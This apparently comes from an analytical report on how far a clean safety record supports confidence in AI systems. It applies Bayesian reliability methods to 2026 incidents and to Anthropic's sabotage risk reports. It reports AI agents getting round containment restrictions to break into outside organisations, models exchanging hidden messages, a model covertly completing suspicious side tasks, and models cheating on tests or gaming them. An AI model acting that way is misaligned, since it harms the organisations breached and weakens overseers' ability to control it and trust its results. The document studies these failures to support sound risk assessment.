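On 30 June 2026, the first three cases had all begun, but the public knew of none of them. Anyone who concluded from the public record that day that the big developers' agents had not broken into outside organisations would have been wrong. The record was still clean in the sense that matters most, since nobody had observed a catastrophe. But the absence of reported break-ins was mostly due to the delay before they became public.

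The lag was three to four months for the earliest cases but only days for Hugging Face, which noticed the attack itself and went public. OpenAI confirmed its part on 21 July (Reuters, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, 2026). In other cases, disclosure depended on the developer. OpenAI did not disclose for weeks that its agents had taken over a German wiki forum, according to Collins (*OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, 2026).

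A fixed reporting delay hides incidents from a larger share of use when use is growing. Suppose that incidents take four months to become public. If use has been constant for four years, about 8% of it falls in the last four months, and incidents from that period are still unreported. If total past use doubles every year, the last four months contain about 21% of it. Those months also include use of the newest models, which are usually the most capable.

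Searching old logs raises d for events that have already happened. In late September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside parties that its models might have affected. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the number had passed 100 by 2 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) puts the material under review at roughly 50 petabytes. The total includes organisations whose websites OpenAI's agents had only disrupted or altered, so not every notification means a break-in. When a count rises because someone has started looking, the rise shows that the earlier count was not a measure of how safe the systems were, but it does not show that they have become more dangerous.

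### When the record omits the kind of failure

People may also record a failure without the details that matter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies this problem for a safety monitor in a self-driving car. Whenever the car proposes a manoeuvre, the monitor either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a *false positive*) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a *false negative*). A coarse log records that the monitor failed, but not which kind of failure occurred.

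They apply conservative Bayesian inference to an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions, and who wants to be 95% confident that it meets some less demanding limit. As long as there are no failures, the missing detail makes no difference to how many clean decisions the assessor needs.

The results differ after a single failure. Suppose the monitor fails once after about 900 billion clean decisions, and confidence drops below 95%. An assessor who doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure needs roughly ten billion more clean decisions to get back to 95%. An assessor who knows which kind occurred, and who assumed from the start that each kind has at least some tiny probability, needs about ten trillion. Without that assumption, an assessor who knows the kind can't get back to 95% after any number of clean decisions.

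The last result arises because an assessor who sets a minimum only for the total failure rate has not ruled out that good monitors fail only by intervening needlessly. If that is so, a single false negative proves that this monitor is not a good one, and no later run of successes can change that conclusion. Setting a minimum for each kind of failure makes a false negative possible for a good monitor, but it may still be extremely improbable.

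An assessor can use a very cautious method on coarse data and still be too optimistic. If the kinds of failure are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest.

They also examine what happens if successive decisions are not independent. Failures may cluster, so a monitor with an unacceptable average failure rate can still have long stretches without failures. In their example, worst-case confidence first rises with the length of the clean run and later falls towards zero. After a very long run, the worst case becomes a monitor in a single long stretch without failures, rather than one that has been lucky at every decision. Confidence falls in this way only if the assessor has some doubt about independence, and the fall takes much longer to appear if that doubt is small.

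Salako and Muhammad assume that the log contains every failure, and they leave out near misses, so their method does not replace d. It becomes relevant to AI once the first incident occurs. "An agent entered a company's systems without permission" could describe an agent that testers had connected to the internet by mistake, or one that got around restrictions meant to contain it. These failures imply different things about what the same model would do in ordinary use, and counting both as "one unauthorised access" hides the difference.

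### What a contained precursor is evidence for

A *precursor* is an incident that contains some of the steps by which a catastrophe could come about. When a precursor ends without a catastrophe, people can learn from the fact that it started and from the fact that it stopped. With H as the hypothesis that the systems are dangerous, the likelihood ratio for H is the product of two factors:

[P(precursor | H) / P(precursor | ¬H)] × [P(contained | precursor, H) / P(contained | precursor, ¬H)].

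A precursor is evidence of danger because dangerous systems produce more of them, but its containment is evidence of safety because precursors are less likely to be contained if the systems are dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precursor has an 80% chance of occurring in a year if the systems are dangerous and a 20% chance if they are not, and that 90% of precursors are contained in the first case and practically all of them in the second. A contained precursor is then 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 times as likely if the systems are dangerous. A person who gave danger a 20% probability should raise it to 47% after seeing one. The precursor alone would have raised it to 50%, so its containment lowers the probability by only three points.

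The hazard rate is the rate of precursors multiplied by the probability that a precursor leads to catastrophe. A contained precursor raises the estimate of the rate of precursors and may lower the estimate of that probability. Containment is weak evidence of safety here because most precursors would end harmlessly even if the systems were dangerous. It is stronger evidence when people are unsure how good the defences are and every precursor faces the same defence.

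To see how the two effects balance, suppose someone starts by treating all values as equally likely, both for the rate of precursors and for the probability that a precursor isn't contained. After k contained precursors in four years, the estimated rate is (k + 1)/4 a year. If one barrier stopped them all, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/(k + 2) that it fails next time. If luck stopped them, with each outcome like a separate coin toss, the probability that the next one isn't contained stays at 1/2.

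| Contained precursors in four years | Expected catastrophes a year, if the same barrier stopped them | Expected catastrophes a year, if luck stopped them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The figures are much too high to use because the starting assumption is as pessimistic as Laplace's, but the pattern is informative. The estimate rises with each precursor in both columns. With a barrier, the increases get smaller and the estimate never passes 0.25, whereas with luck the increases stay the same size.

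A contained precursor can also be good news on balance. Someone who already knows how often precursors occur learns from another one only that the barrier held. A bank that expects a thousand attempted break-ins a year is rightly reassured when its locks stop all of them. But nobody had a well-established rate for AI agents attacking outside organisations before 2026, so a large part of what people learned was that such attacks happen at all.

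### The O-rings of the space shuttle

NASA managers misread precursors of this kind before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets, and all seven people on board died. Gas had eroded the O-rings or leaked past them on several earlier flights, but those flights all returned safely.

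In an appendix to the report of the commission that investigated the accident, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. There had been 24 flights before Challenger's last. A risk of 1 in 100 gives a 79% chance of 24 clean flights, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 makes them almost certain. The likelihood ratio is about 1.27, so the clean record was only weak evidence for the lower estimate over the higher one, even though they differed by a factor of a thousand.

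The erosion was much better evidence. Engineers had designed the rings not to erode at all, so erosion was far more likely if something was wrong with the design than if the joints worked as intended. Officials drew the opposite conclusion. When gas eroded one ring to a third of the depth at which the seal would fail, they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge built to carry a certain load undamaged. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it did not collapse.

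Erosion was also worse on some flights than on others, and nobody understood why, so there was no reason to expect it to stop at a third the next time. Feynman compared the managers' reliance on earlier successes to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the second. In the table's terms, the managers treated the rings as a proven barrier, when the outcome had depended on conditions that varied from launch to launch.

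### Barriers and luck in the 2026 incidents

The same distinction applies to the AI incidents. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, so OpenAI's monitoring did not end the attack. Tom's Guide notes that OpenAI also conceded warning signs in the preceding weeks could have led it to respond earlier. The fact that the attack did not get worse is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's controls work well.

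In the Medicare case, investigators found no patient records among the files that the agent reached. This limited the harm, but it is evidence about defences only if some control kept the agent away from patient records. If the portal held no patient records, the same behaviour on a different website could have exposed some. The OpenAI agent that wrote scripts for copying email never ran them. Unless some control prevented it from doing so, the case is evidence about the agent's behaviour but little evidence about the defences around it.

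The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to obtain credentials for the company's cloud systems. Related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies. Perplexity has reason to trust that defence more, but the two breaches are evidence against assuming that companies in general have an effective one.

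A larger campaign in September also gives mixed evidence. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* reports that the security firm GreyNoise found that attackers using AI had compromised at least 440 installations of a print-management program, belonging to 395 organisations in 48 countries. A firewall blocked one attempt elsewhere, and for most of the identified victims, the attackers did not gain full administrative control. People directed the campaign, so it is evidence about misuse and defences, not about whether AI agents exceed their instructions.

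### How observers changed their estimates

Before and after the July attack, the blogger Liam Robins published unusually detailed estimates of "P(doom)", by which he means roughly the probability that advanced AI destroys or irreversibly harms humanity. The estimates concern future systems rather than those now in use, but they show how the incidents affected one careful observer's views.

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, assigned probabilities to a series of claims, each of which would prevent disaster if true, and arrived at a 30.63% probability of disaster. He then multiplied this by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because *superforecasters* (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) thought the risk was tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. The result was 2.76%. He called these multipliers Bayes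 factors, another name for likelihood ratios, but likelihood ratios multiply odds, not probabilities. Applying them to the odds gives a probability of 3.8%.

Robins raised the figure to 3.38% after revising some inputs. In August 2026, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) put it about five times higher. Very little of the increase came from new evidence about AI. His estimate before any discount had risen from about 37.5% to 42.2%, which with the old multipliers would have raised the final figure only from 3.4% to 3.8%. The rest of the increase came from a change of method. He dropped the discounts for past survival and for the apparent calm of developers and officials, and averaged his estimate with the superforecasters', giving theirs a weight of 60%.

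After incidents in which models broke into databases and exchanged hidden messages, he lowered his probability that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15%, although he called this evidence "fairly weak". But he raised his probability that people would identify and stop a dangerous AI, from 20% to 30%, because the incidents had been public and limited, and companies and governments had reacted. The incidents also indirectly led him to stop taking the developers' confidence as reassurance, because OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted problems in controlling their own models.

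The superforecasters' median estimate was a 0.88% chance that AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins notes that this was higher than in earlier rounds of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the answers in May and June 2026, so they cannot reflect the attack on Hugging Face.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post by someone at an AI safety organisation, describes a larger change of view but gives no new number. The writer had put the risk at 5 to 15%, admittedly on instinct. After the attack, the writer came to see a serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds, but still thought it more likely than not that something would prevent it. The writer admits that much of this change came from how vivid the event was. Many people in AI safety had, by the writer's account, already expected something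 like it, so they had less reason to change their minds.

### The case for reading less into the incidents

Google, Meta and Anthropic offer a more reassuring interpretation. According to Tom's Guide, they traced their cases to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. Meta said that its model had not escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment. The tests were hacking exercises, so the models were roughly following their instructions, but against the wrong targets. The known harm was limited, and Eurasia Review cautions that the Indian cases give no grounds for attributing malicious intent to the AI systems.

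The misconfiguration is a good reason to lower the first factor in the likelihood ratio. A hacking test with a faulty boundary might produce a break-in even if the same model would be harmless in an office, so the break-in is weaker evidence of danger in ordinary use. But the misconfiguration doesn't explain why the model acted against a real company once it could reach one, and people will misconfigure systems in ordinary use too.

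The explanation also does not fit the largest case. Tom's Guide separates OpenAI from the other three companies because OpenAI's agents actively worked around restrictions meant to contain them, and OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face to misaligned behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also investigated the attack, so that account does not rest on OpenAI's word alone.

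## Carrying a safety record over to a new model or a wider use

Much of the clean record since 2022 comes from AI models that developers have replaced, and from narrower uses than today's. It can still be evidence about current models. The strength of that evidence depends on how many separate tests the record contains and how closely the old models and uses resemble the new ones.

### What counts as one trial

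The formula (1 − p)^n for the chance of n clean trials requires the trials to be independent. Conversations with a single AI model are not, because every copy of the model runs on the same *weights*, the numbers set by training, so a flaw in one copy is in all of them. A billion clean conversations provide a great deal of evidence about ordinary conversations with that model, but they count as only one result about whether the developer's training method produces safe models.

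Which unit to count depends on the claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has had a billion conversations, that on 20 occasions it could have done great harm with nobody checking, and that developers using similar methods have released 30 models. Suppose also that nothing has gone badly wrong in any of these cases.

| Claim | One trial | Clean trials | Upper limit on the risk per trial, at 95% confidence |
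| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversations with this model go well | A conversation | 1 billion | 3 in a billion |
| This model behaves well when it could do great harm unchecked | An occasion of that kind | 20 | 14% |
| This way of training produces safe models | A model | 30 | 9.5% |

All three rows describe the same clean record. Even the last row may overstate the evidence for safety, because models trained by a few companies on similar data could share a flaw. They would then count as fewer than 30 independent trials.

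Failures also come in groups. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, but for most purposes that counts as one failure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why other kinds of software fail in bursts. Inputs often change gradually, so a system that strays into a region it can't handle tends to stay there for a while. One error can corrupt the software's internal state and make the next error more likely. The surroundings can also get harder, as when an aircraft flies into rough weather. As with the self-driving car's monitor, clustered failures leave long clean stretches.

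### When more clean tests lower confidence

Suppose an assessor thinks a system's tests are probably independent but isn't certain. Salako and Zhao describe the system with x, the average chance that a test fails, and λ, the chance that a test fails if the previous one did. The tests are independent when λ equals x, but when λ is larger, failures cluster and so do successes.

Every failure comes after either a failure or a success. If q is the chance of failing just after a success, the average failure rate stays at x only if

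x = λx + q(1 − x), which gives q = (1 − λ)x / (1 − x).

A run of n clean tests needs one success at the start and then n − 1 successes that each follow a success, so its probability is

(1 − x) × (1 − q)^(n−1).

If the tests are independent, q equals x, and the probability of passing n tests in a row is (1 − x)^n. At the other extreme, λ is 1 and q is 0, so the system either fails every test or passes every test. The probability that it passes them all is then 1 − x, however long the run. If x is 1 in 10,000, such a system has a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests in a row.

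In Salako and Zhao's baseline example, the assessor wants to know whether the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and starts 75% confident that it is at most 1 in 100,000. They apply conservative Bayesian inference, which calculates the worst case that the assessor's stated beliefs allow. The table shows this worst case for an assessor who is certain that the tests are independent and for one who gives clustering a 5% probability. In the last column, the assessor is instead 75% confident that the system has no faults.

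| Clean tests | Independence certain | 5% doubt about independence | 5% doubt, but the system may have no faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 35,000 | 98.6% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.07% | 94% |

The third column rises at first because clean tests rule out systems that fail fairly often and independently, and by 35,000 tests most of these have been ruled out. The main remaining possibilities are a good system that fails once in 100,000 tests and a stuck one. The good system should fail about ten times in a million tests, and its chance of never failing is about 1 in 22,000. The stuck system almost certainly passes them all. A perfect record over a million tests therefore strongly favors the stuck system, even though the assessor initially gave it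 only a 5% probability.

This is partly due to the method's pessimism, since in the worst case the good system's failure rate is never below 1 in 100,000. An assessor who thought the rate might be much lower would take a long clean run as a sign that it was. Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for this in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* by starting from a complete, smooth prior over failure rates. Confidence then falls more slowly, but they prove that it still tends to zero if the assessor allows any chance of clustering. With one of their priors, which has a mean failure rate of 1 in 10,000 tests, a 5% doubt leaves worst-case confidence at about 17% after a million clean tests and 2% after ten million.

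The fall doesn't happen in the last column because a system without faults predicts a perfect record just as well as a stuck one does. Neither gains on the other as the tests go on. If θ is the prior confidence that the system has no faults, φ₂ the prior probability of clustering and b the failure rate that the assessor wants to exclude, confidence levels off at

θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ₂).

With values of 75% and 5%, the limit is just under 94%. More tests can't raise it, so the assessor needs another kind of evidence to distinguish the two systems. Salako and Zhao think that a nuclear reactor's protection system may be simple enough to have no faults, but that driving software that relies on machine learning is not. An AI model's risk of catastrophe could still be practically zero if the model lacks the ability to cause one, but that reason would not apply to a more capable successor.

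An assessor can end up more confident in a system after a few failures than after none. A failure followed by a success shows that the system isn't stuck repeating one outcome. In Salako and Zhao's example of a self-driving fleet, confidence can then approach certainty as the fleet drives more miles without failure. But each failure also greatly increases the testing required, and consecutive failures increase it more. Small AI incidents may similarly help support claims about small harms, but better evidence would not justify a catastrophe.

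This is consistent with the earlier result that a period without a catastrophe must lower the probability that the systems are dangerous. In that result, "dangerous" meant likely to cause a catastrophe in the period. Salako and Zhao instead consider the average failure rate per test. A stuck system can have a higher average failure rate than a good one and still be much less likely to fail during the run. Salako and Zhao note that other measures, such as the probability of no future failure, might behave differently.

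A stuck system that has passed its first test will never fail, provided that nothing changes. Salako and Zhao suggest that an unreliable system might pass a very long series of tests because the tests were unrepresentatively easy or because nobody noticed the failures. If the tests were easy, the system will start to fail when it moves on to harder work. Their model assumes fixed conditions and cannot represent a software update, so it can't be used to predict what happens after such changes.

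### The assumption that the new system is no worse

The strictest approach is to start the record again after any change to the system or its use. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think it is reasonable to consider this too harsh. A small change can make a system much less reliable but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less than before.

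Their alternative is to state how confident one is that the new situation is no worse than the old. Let X_A be the unknown chance of failure per trial before the change and X_B the chance after it. The assessor judges that

P(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ,

where φ might be 0.9. The old record is evidence about X_A, and φ carries some of that evidence over to X_B.

The remaining doubt, 1 − φ, needs a specific basis. When a company replaces an old program with one developed by better methods, the new one could still be worse. Better methods tend to produce better programs, but the new program could be an unusually poor product of a good process, or the old one an unusually good product of a worse process. Bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs, so if the company has only repaired known defects, φ depends on how often similar repairs have made programs worse. A change of environment is easier to judge when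 the old environment was deliberately made harder than the new one, as in a stress test, though the testers may have been wrong about what is hard for the system.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) gives a worked example of a self-driving car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. Its trials are *scenarios*, short sequences of traffic events. Rain, darkness or similar difficulties make 14% of scenarios adverse in the cold months and 9% in the warm months. The assessor is therefore 90% confident that the warm season is no worse (φ = 0.9). The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season separately, that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000, and wants to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 in the warm season.

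In a numerical example with assumed figures, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find that 200 clean warm-season scenarios, with no cold-season record, give a worst-case confidence of 84.4% in the safety claim. Adding an old record of 1,000 clean cold-season scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. Those 1,000 old scenarios add as much confidence as about 120 new warm-season ones, or roughly eight old scenarios for each new one. The benefit levels off as the old record grows. The paper states the theorem behind these results without its proof.

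A simplified version shows why the benefit levels off. Suppose that each season is either safe, with no failures ever, or dangerous, and that the 80% and 90% from the example still hold. The warm season is worse only if it is dangerous and the cold season is safe, so that combination has a probability of 10%. The probabilities of the other three combinations follow from the two 80% figures.

| | Warm season safe | Warm season dangerous |
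| --- | --- | --- |
| Cold season safe | 70% | 10% |
| Cold season dangerous | 10% | 10% |

An endless clean record in winter would rule out the bottom row, raising the probability that summer is safe from 80% to 70/80, or 87.5%. Only summer driving or a better argument about summer could raise it further, because winter driving provides no evidence about whether summer is worse than winter.

In this study, the car stayed the same and only its surroundings changed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates and other changes to the system for future work. Salako and colleagues use the same formulas whether the system or its environment changes, but for a new AI model we lack a good reason to choose one value of φ over another. A city keeps weather statistics for its seasons, whereas no comparable data exist on the aims of a model that nobody has used yet.

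### Better aims and greater abilities

The overall chance of failure is a sum over the kinds of task that a system meets. Each kind contributes the share of tasks that are of that kind, t, multiplied by the chance that the system fails at them, q:

chance of failure = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + tₙqₙ.

Salako and colleagues use this sum to explain when a stress test carries over to real use. The test must not change any q, and it must give more weight to the kinds of task with a high q. Wider use of an AI model changes the share of each kind of task. A new model changes the chances of failure, and usually the shares too, because people give a better model harder work.

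Suppose, with invented figures, that a model fails badly in one office task in a billion, and in one task in a million when it acts on its own as an agent. If agent tasks grow from 1% of its work to 20%, the average chance of failure rises about 18 times, although the model hasn't changed. The no-worse assumption is false here, as it is when the car in the earlier example goes from summer to winter driving.

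In its risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) expected companies and individuals to use the model more widely than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and to give it more power to act. It argued that most of the new uses would be larger versions of uses people had already tried. That is a sensible reason to carry over some evidence from the earlier model, but a larger version of an old use may also have less supervision or higher stakes.

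Applying an old model's safety record to a new one requires assumptions about both how often the new model will attempt something harmful, or blunder into it, and how often it will then succeed in causing great harm by its own action. Better training may make attempts rarer while greater ability makes success more likely. If the old model attempts something dangerous once in 10 million tasks and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and its successor attempts it half as often but succeeds once in 100, the successor is five times as likely to cause great harm on a given task.

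Someone could therefore be 90% confident that a new model's aims are no worse than the old one's, but only 20% confident that its consequences are no worse. Carrying a clean record over to the new model depends on the 20% figure, because a catastrophe is a consequence. A developer who argues that the new model is less risky because it behaves better has supported only the claim about its aims.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, illustrates both halves of the problem. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic found the model much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention, when told to do so. Anthropic later told METR that these tests had flaws and that the model's true performance was probably lower. The review also reports that, while measuring how long a task each model could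 complete, METR found 5 runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did. METR warns that this comparison is rough because its equipment and its methods for detecting cheating differed between the two. Cheating on a programming task is also much less serious than seeking a catastrophe, but the result is a reason to doubt that even the assumption about aims holds automatically from one version to the next.

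Doubt about whether a safety record carries over also grows with each release. If each new model has a 90% chance of being no worse than the last, and these chances are independent, then the chance that none of five successive releases was worse than its predecessor is 0.9^5, or 59%. A model's own record can replace the evidence lost with each release, but only if the model stays in use long enough to build one. When releases are close together, the newest model has only a short record.

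### How Anthropic uses its deployment record

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed arguments of this type in its reports on *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. In these reports, Anthropic examines whether models already in wide use have shown signs of *coherent misaligned goals*, harmful aims that a model pursues consistently across many situations. It doesn't treat a lack of catastrophes as the main evidence.

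Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 gives experience with earlier models as the first reason for expecting the new one to lack harmful goals. It argues that people have used Opus 4.5 and earlier models so widely, including for important work, that someone would probably have seen warning signs if any of them had pursued such goals. It also argues that Opus 4.6 is similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and ability for the same conclusion to apply.

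The opening step argues from the absence of warning signs, so its strength depends on how likely those signs would have been if the model were dangerous. They would be more likely than a catastrophe, because a model with harmful goals might give itself away in thousands of small acts long before it caused mass death, and many researchers study these models to catch such behavior. The absence of warning signs can therefore be informative even when the absence of catastrophes is not. Anthropic concedes that a model could in principle refrain from any noticeable act for many months to avoid getting caught. It thinks this is very unlikely at present levels of ability, unless earlier, clumsier failures had already revealed the risk.

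Applying Opus 4.5's safety record to Opus 4.6 relies on the assumption that the newer model's aims are no worse, but Anthropic does not quantify that assumption. It writes that "this is not a fully general form of argument". The argument works only if the developer has already deployed a model with similar training, that model was not dramatically less capable, and it showed no significant early warning signs although people were looking for them. Anthropic adds that even between similar models, someone could have tampered with the training data.

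Anthropic also sets limits beyond which its conclusions no longer apply unless it investigates further. One is a new model with five times as much reinforcement learning (training by reward), or with gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in computing power. Another is an improvement in reasoning equal to three months of progress at the early-2025 pace. Almost any newly adjusted model needs at least some tests of its aims repeated, because small changes late in training can alter behaviour considerably. By Anthropic's account, then, a clean record lasts for a few months of progress and only supplements fresh tests.

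METR accepted the overall rating but doubted how similar the two models were. Anthropic had given it confidential details of how their training differed. METR concluded from these details and its own measurements that the changes were plausibly too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. In the terms used above, METR thought φ was lower than Anthropic did. It classed this disagreement as minor because the case for low risk also relied on direct tests of Opus 4.6 and on limits to its abilities.

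METR did give weight to the new model's own record. By its March 2026 review, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for some weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability, and METR wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident in its conclusion. This fits the car example, where one clean scenario in the new setting was worth about eight in the old. But a few clean weeks are evidence only against failures that would have shown up in that time. Suppose METR had put the chance that the model was seriously dangerous at 2%, and the chance that a dangerous model would have caused a major incident by then at 30%. The clean weeks would lower the 2% to about 1.4%.

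### The record as a test of the tests

Anthropic's 2025 report left out most of what the company had learned from Opus 4 after its release, because Anthropic wanted an argument it could reuse for later models. A new model has no deployment record on the day it comes out, so an argument that depended on months of clean use could not justify releasing it.

The report made one exception, for evidence about the tests themselves. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had tested its behaviour in many simulated situations. If the model had been hiding something, or if the tests had missed an important kind of behaviour, it would probably have surprised people in real use. Anthropic reported that later tests with new or improved methods mostly agreed with the earlier results. The most worrying new finding was that in long conversations, Opus 4 tended to encourage users who seemed delusional. Anthropic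 was concerned about this but did not consider it relevant to sabotage.

Using a record this way avoids some of the trouble with the no-worse assumption. The developer carries over confidence in a testing method and can apply that method afresh to each model. Similarly, a weather forecaster earns trust by being right about earlier days, even though those days were not like tomorrow.

Deployment can check safety tests only against the kinds of behaviour that occur in deployment. Anthropic gives the example of a model that wrote programs to pass particular tests instead of solving the problem, which it did both before and after release. Successfully predicting common faults is modest evidence that the same methods would detect a rare and dangerous one. A more capable model may also recognise more easily that it is being tested, so a method that worked well on its predecessors could fail without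 any visible change in the results.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied on the record. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might be able to act on harmful aims without writing out its reasoning, in which case the report's tests would miss them. METR judged this unlikely, citing experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and agreed that the risk was very low. It also advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, and to share them with reviewers, to make its claims of finding no concerning incidents more convincing. Without such documentation, an outsider can't tell whether a clean record means that no incidents occurred or that they weren't recorded.

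Outsiders also have difficulty checking the claim that two models are alike. Anthropic redacted the details of how its models differed, mainly to protect commercial secrets. METR saw an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into Sonnet 3.7, but it could not directly verify the figure. The public has to trust the developer's value for φ, which one reviewer has partly checked.

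### Wider use and warning signs

The two reports also differ on wider use. In 2025, Anthropic listed among its conditions that no other major AI developer should be using a Claude model at scale, because a developer that took fewer precautions might give the model better opportunities for sabotage. The list for Opus 4.6 omitted this condition, and METR rated the omission a significant issue. A clean record inside Anthropic is evidence about how a model behaves under Anthropic's conditions, and nobody had shown that φ was high for use at a rival developer.

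Later in 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations, which made it harder to meet the requirement that earlier models showed no significant warning signs. If the breaches were due entirely to faulty test environments, they are weak evidence about the models' aims. But a developer who treats months without warning signs as evidence that the next model is safe has to become less confident of that when a warning sign appears.

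### What the ratings leave out

In the 2025 report, Anthropic called the sabotage risk from Opus 4 "very low, but not completely negligible". It called the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a February assessment of the company's activities as a whole, gives sabotage the same rating and again lists experience with prior models as one reason.

The wording of the risk estimate hardly changed between two models of quite different ability, and it is too coarse to show whether the risk stayed the same or grew several times over. In 2025 Anthropic explained that it did not understand the possible routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a probability. That is a fair reason for not giving one, but without a probability nobody can work out how much the deployment record changed the estimate, or how much it should have.

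The February report also concludes that Anthropic's development and deployment of AI to date pass a cost-benefit test for society. It cites the low ratings and the useful work that the company's position makes possible. This conclusion is a judgement about what to do, and a reader could accept every rating and still reject it.

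## Dangers that would leave the record clean until late

Some people who think AI is dangerous thought a catastrophe was possible in any year of wide use. Others thought one couldn't happen until the systems became much more capable. Four years without a catastrophe count against the first group's view, but they are what the second group predicted.

### Three hypotheses instead of two

Suppose someone in late 2022 divided their belief among three hypotheses. Under "no danger", AI systems will never cause a catastrophe. Under "steady danger", the chance that they cause one is 20% each year from the start. Under "later danger", they cannot cause one, whatever their aims, until they reach a certain level of ability, the *capability threshold*. The example assumes that they have not yet reached it. "Danger" includes future systems as well as those now in use.

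| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of four clean years | Prior × chance | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No danger | 40% | 100% | 40.0% | 45.4% |
| Steady danger | 20% | 41% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Later danger | 40% | 100% | 40.0% | 45.4% |

The chance of four clean years under steady danger is 0.8^4, or 41%. The products in the fourth column add up to 88.2%, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. The total probability of danger falls from 60% to about 55%. The probability of steady danger falls by more than half, and the other two hypotheses gain equally. The clean record therefore makes later danger more probable than before, but the odds between later danger and no danger remain even, as they were in 2022.

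Further clean years below the threshold would lower only the probability of steady danger, so the total probability of danger would fall toward 50% but never below it.

In 2022, the risk for the coming year was 20% of 20%, or 4%. After four clean years it is 20% of 9.3%, or 1.9%, provided that the systems stay below the threshold all year. If they cross it on the first day, and the yearly risk above it is also 20%, the risk is 10.9%. Whether the clean record makes next year look safer therefore depends on whether the systems will cross the threshold.

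Two people can agree on the total probability of danger and still learn very different amounts from the same record. Everyone in the next table began with a 60% probability of danger.

| Prior for steady danger | Prior for later danger | Total danger after four clean years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |
| 50% | 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 40% | 55% |
| 0% | 60% | 60% |

An argument about "the" evidential value of the clean record is often really an argument about which row the other person should be in.

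### Systems that are not yet able

The simplest reason to expect a clean record at first is that AI systems are still too weak to cause a disaster. A ten-year-old who has never driven has no crashes on record either, but that isn't evidence that the child would drive safely. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio separates two conditions for disaster: the ability to kill people on a large scale and a goal that leads the system to do so. Until a system has the ability, its clean record provides no information about its goal. Bengio also complains that people often discuss the risk as though AI would stay at its present level forever.

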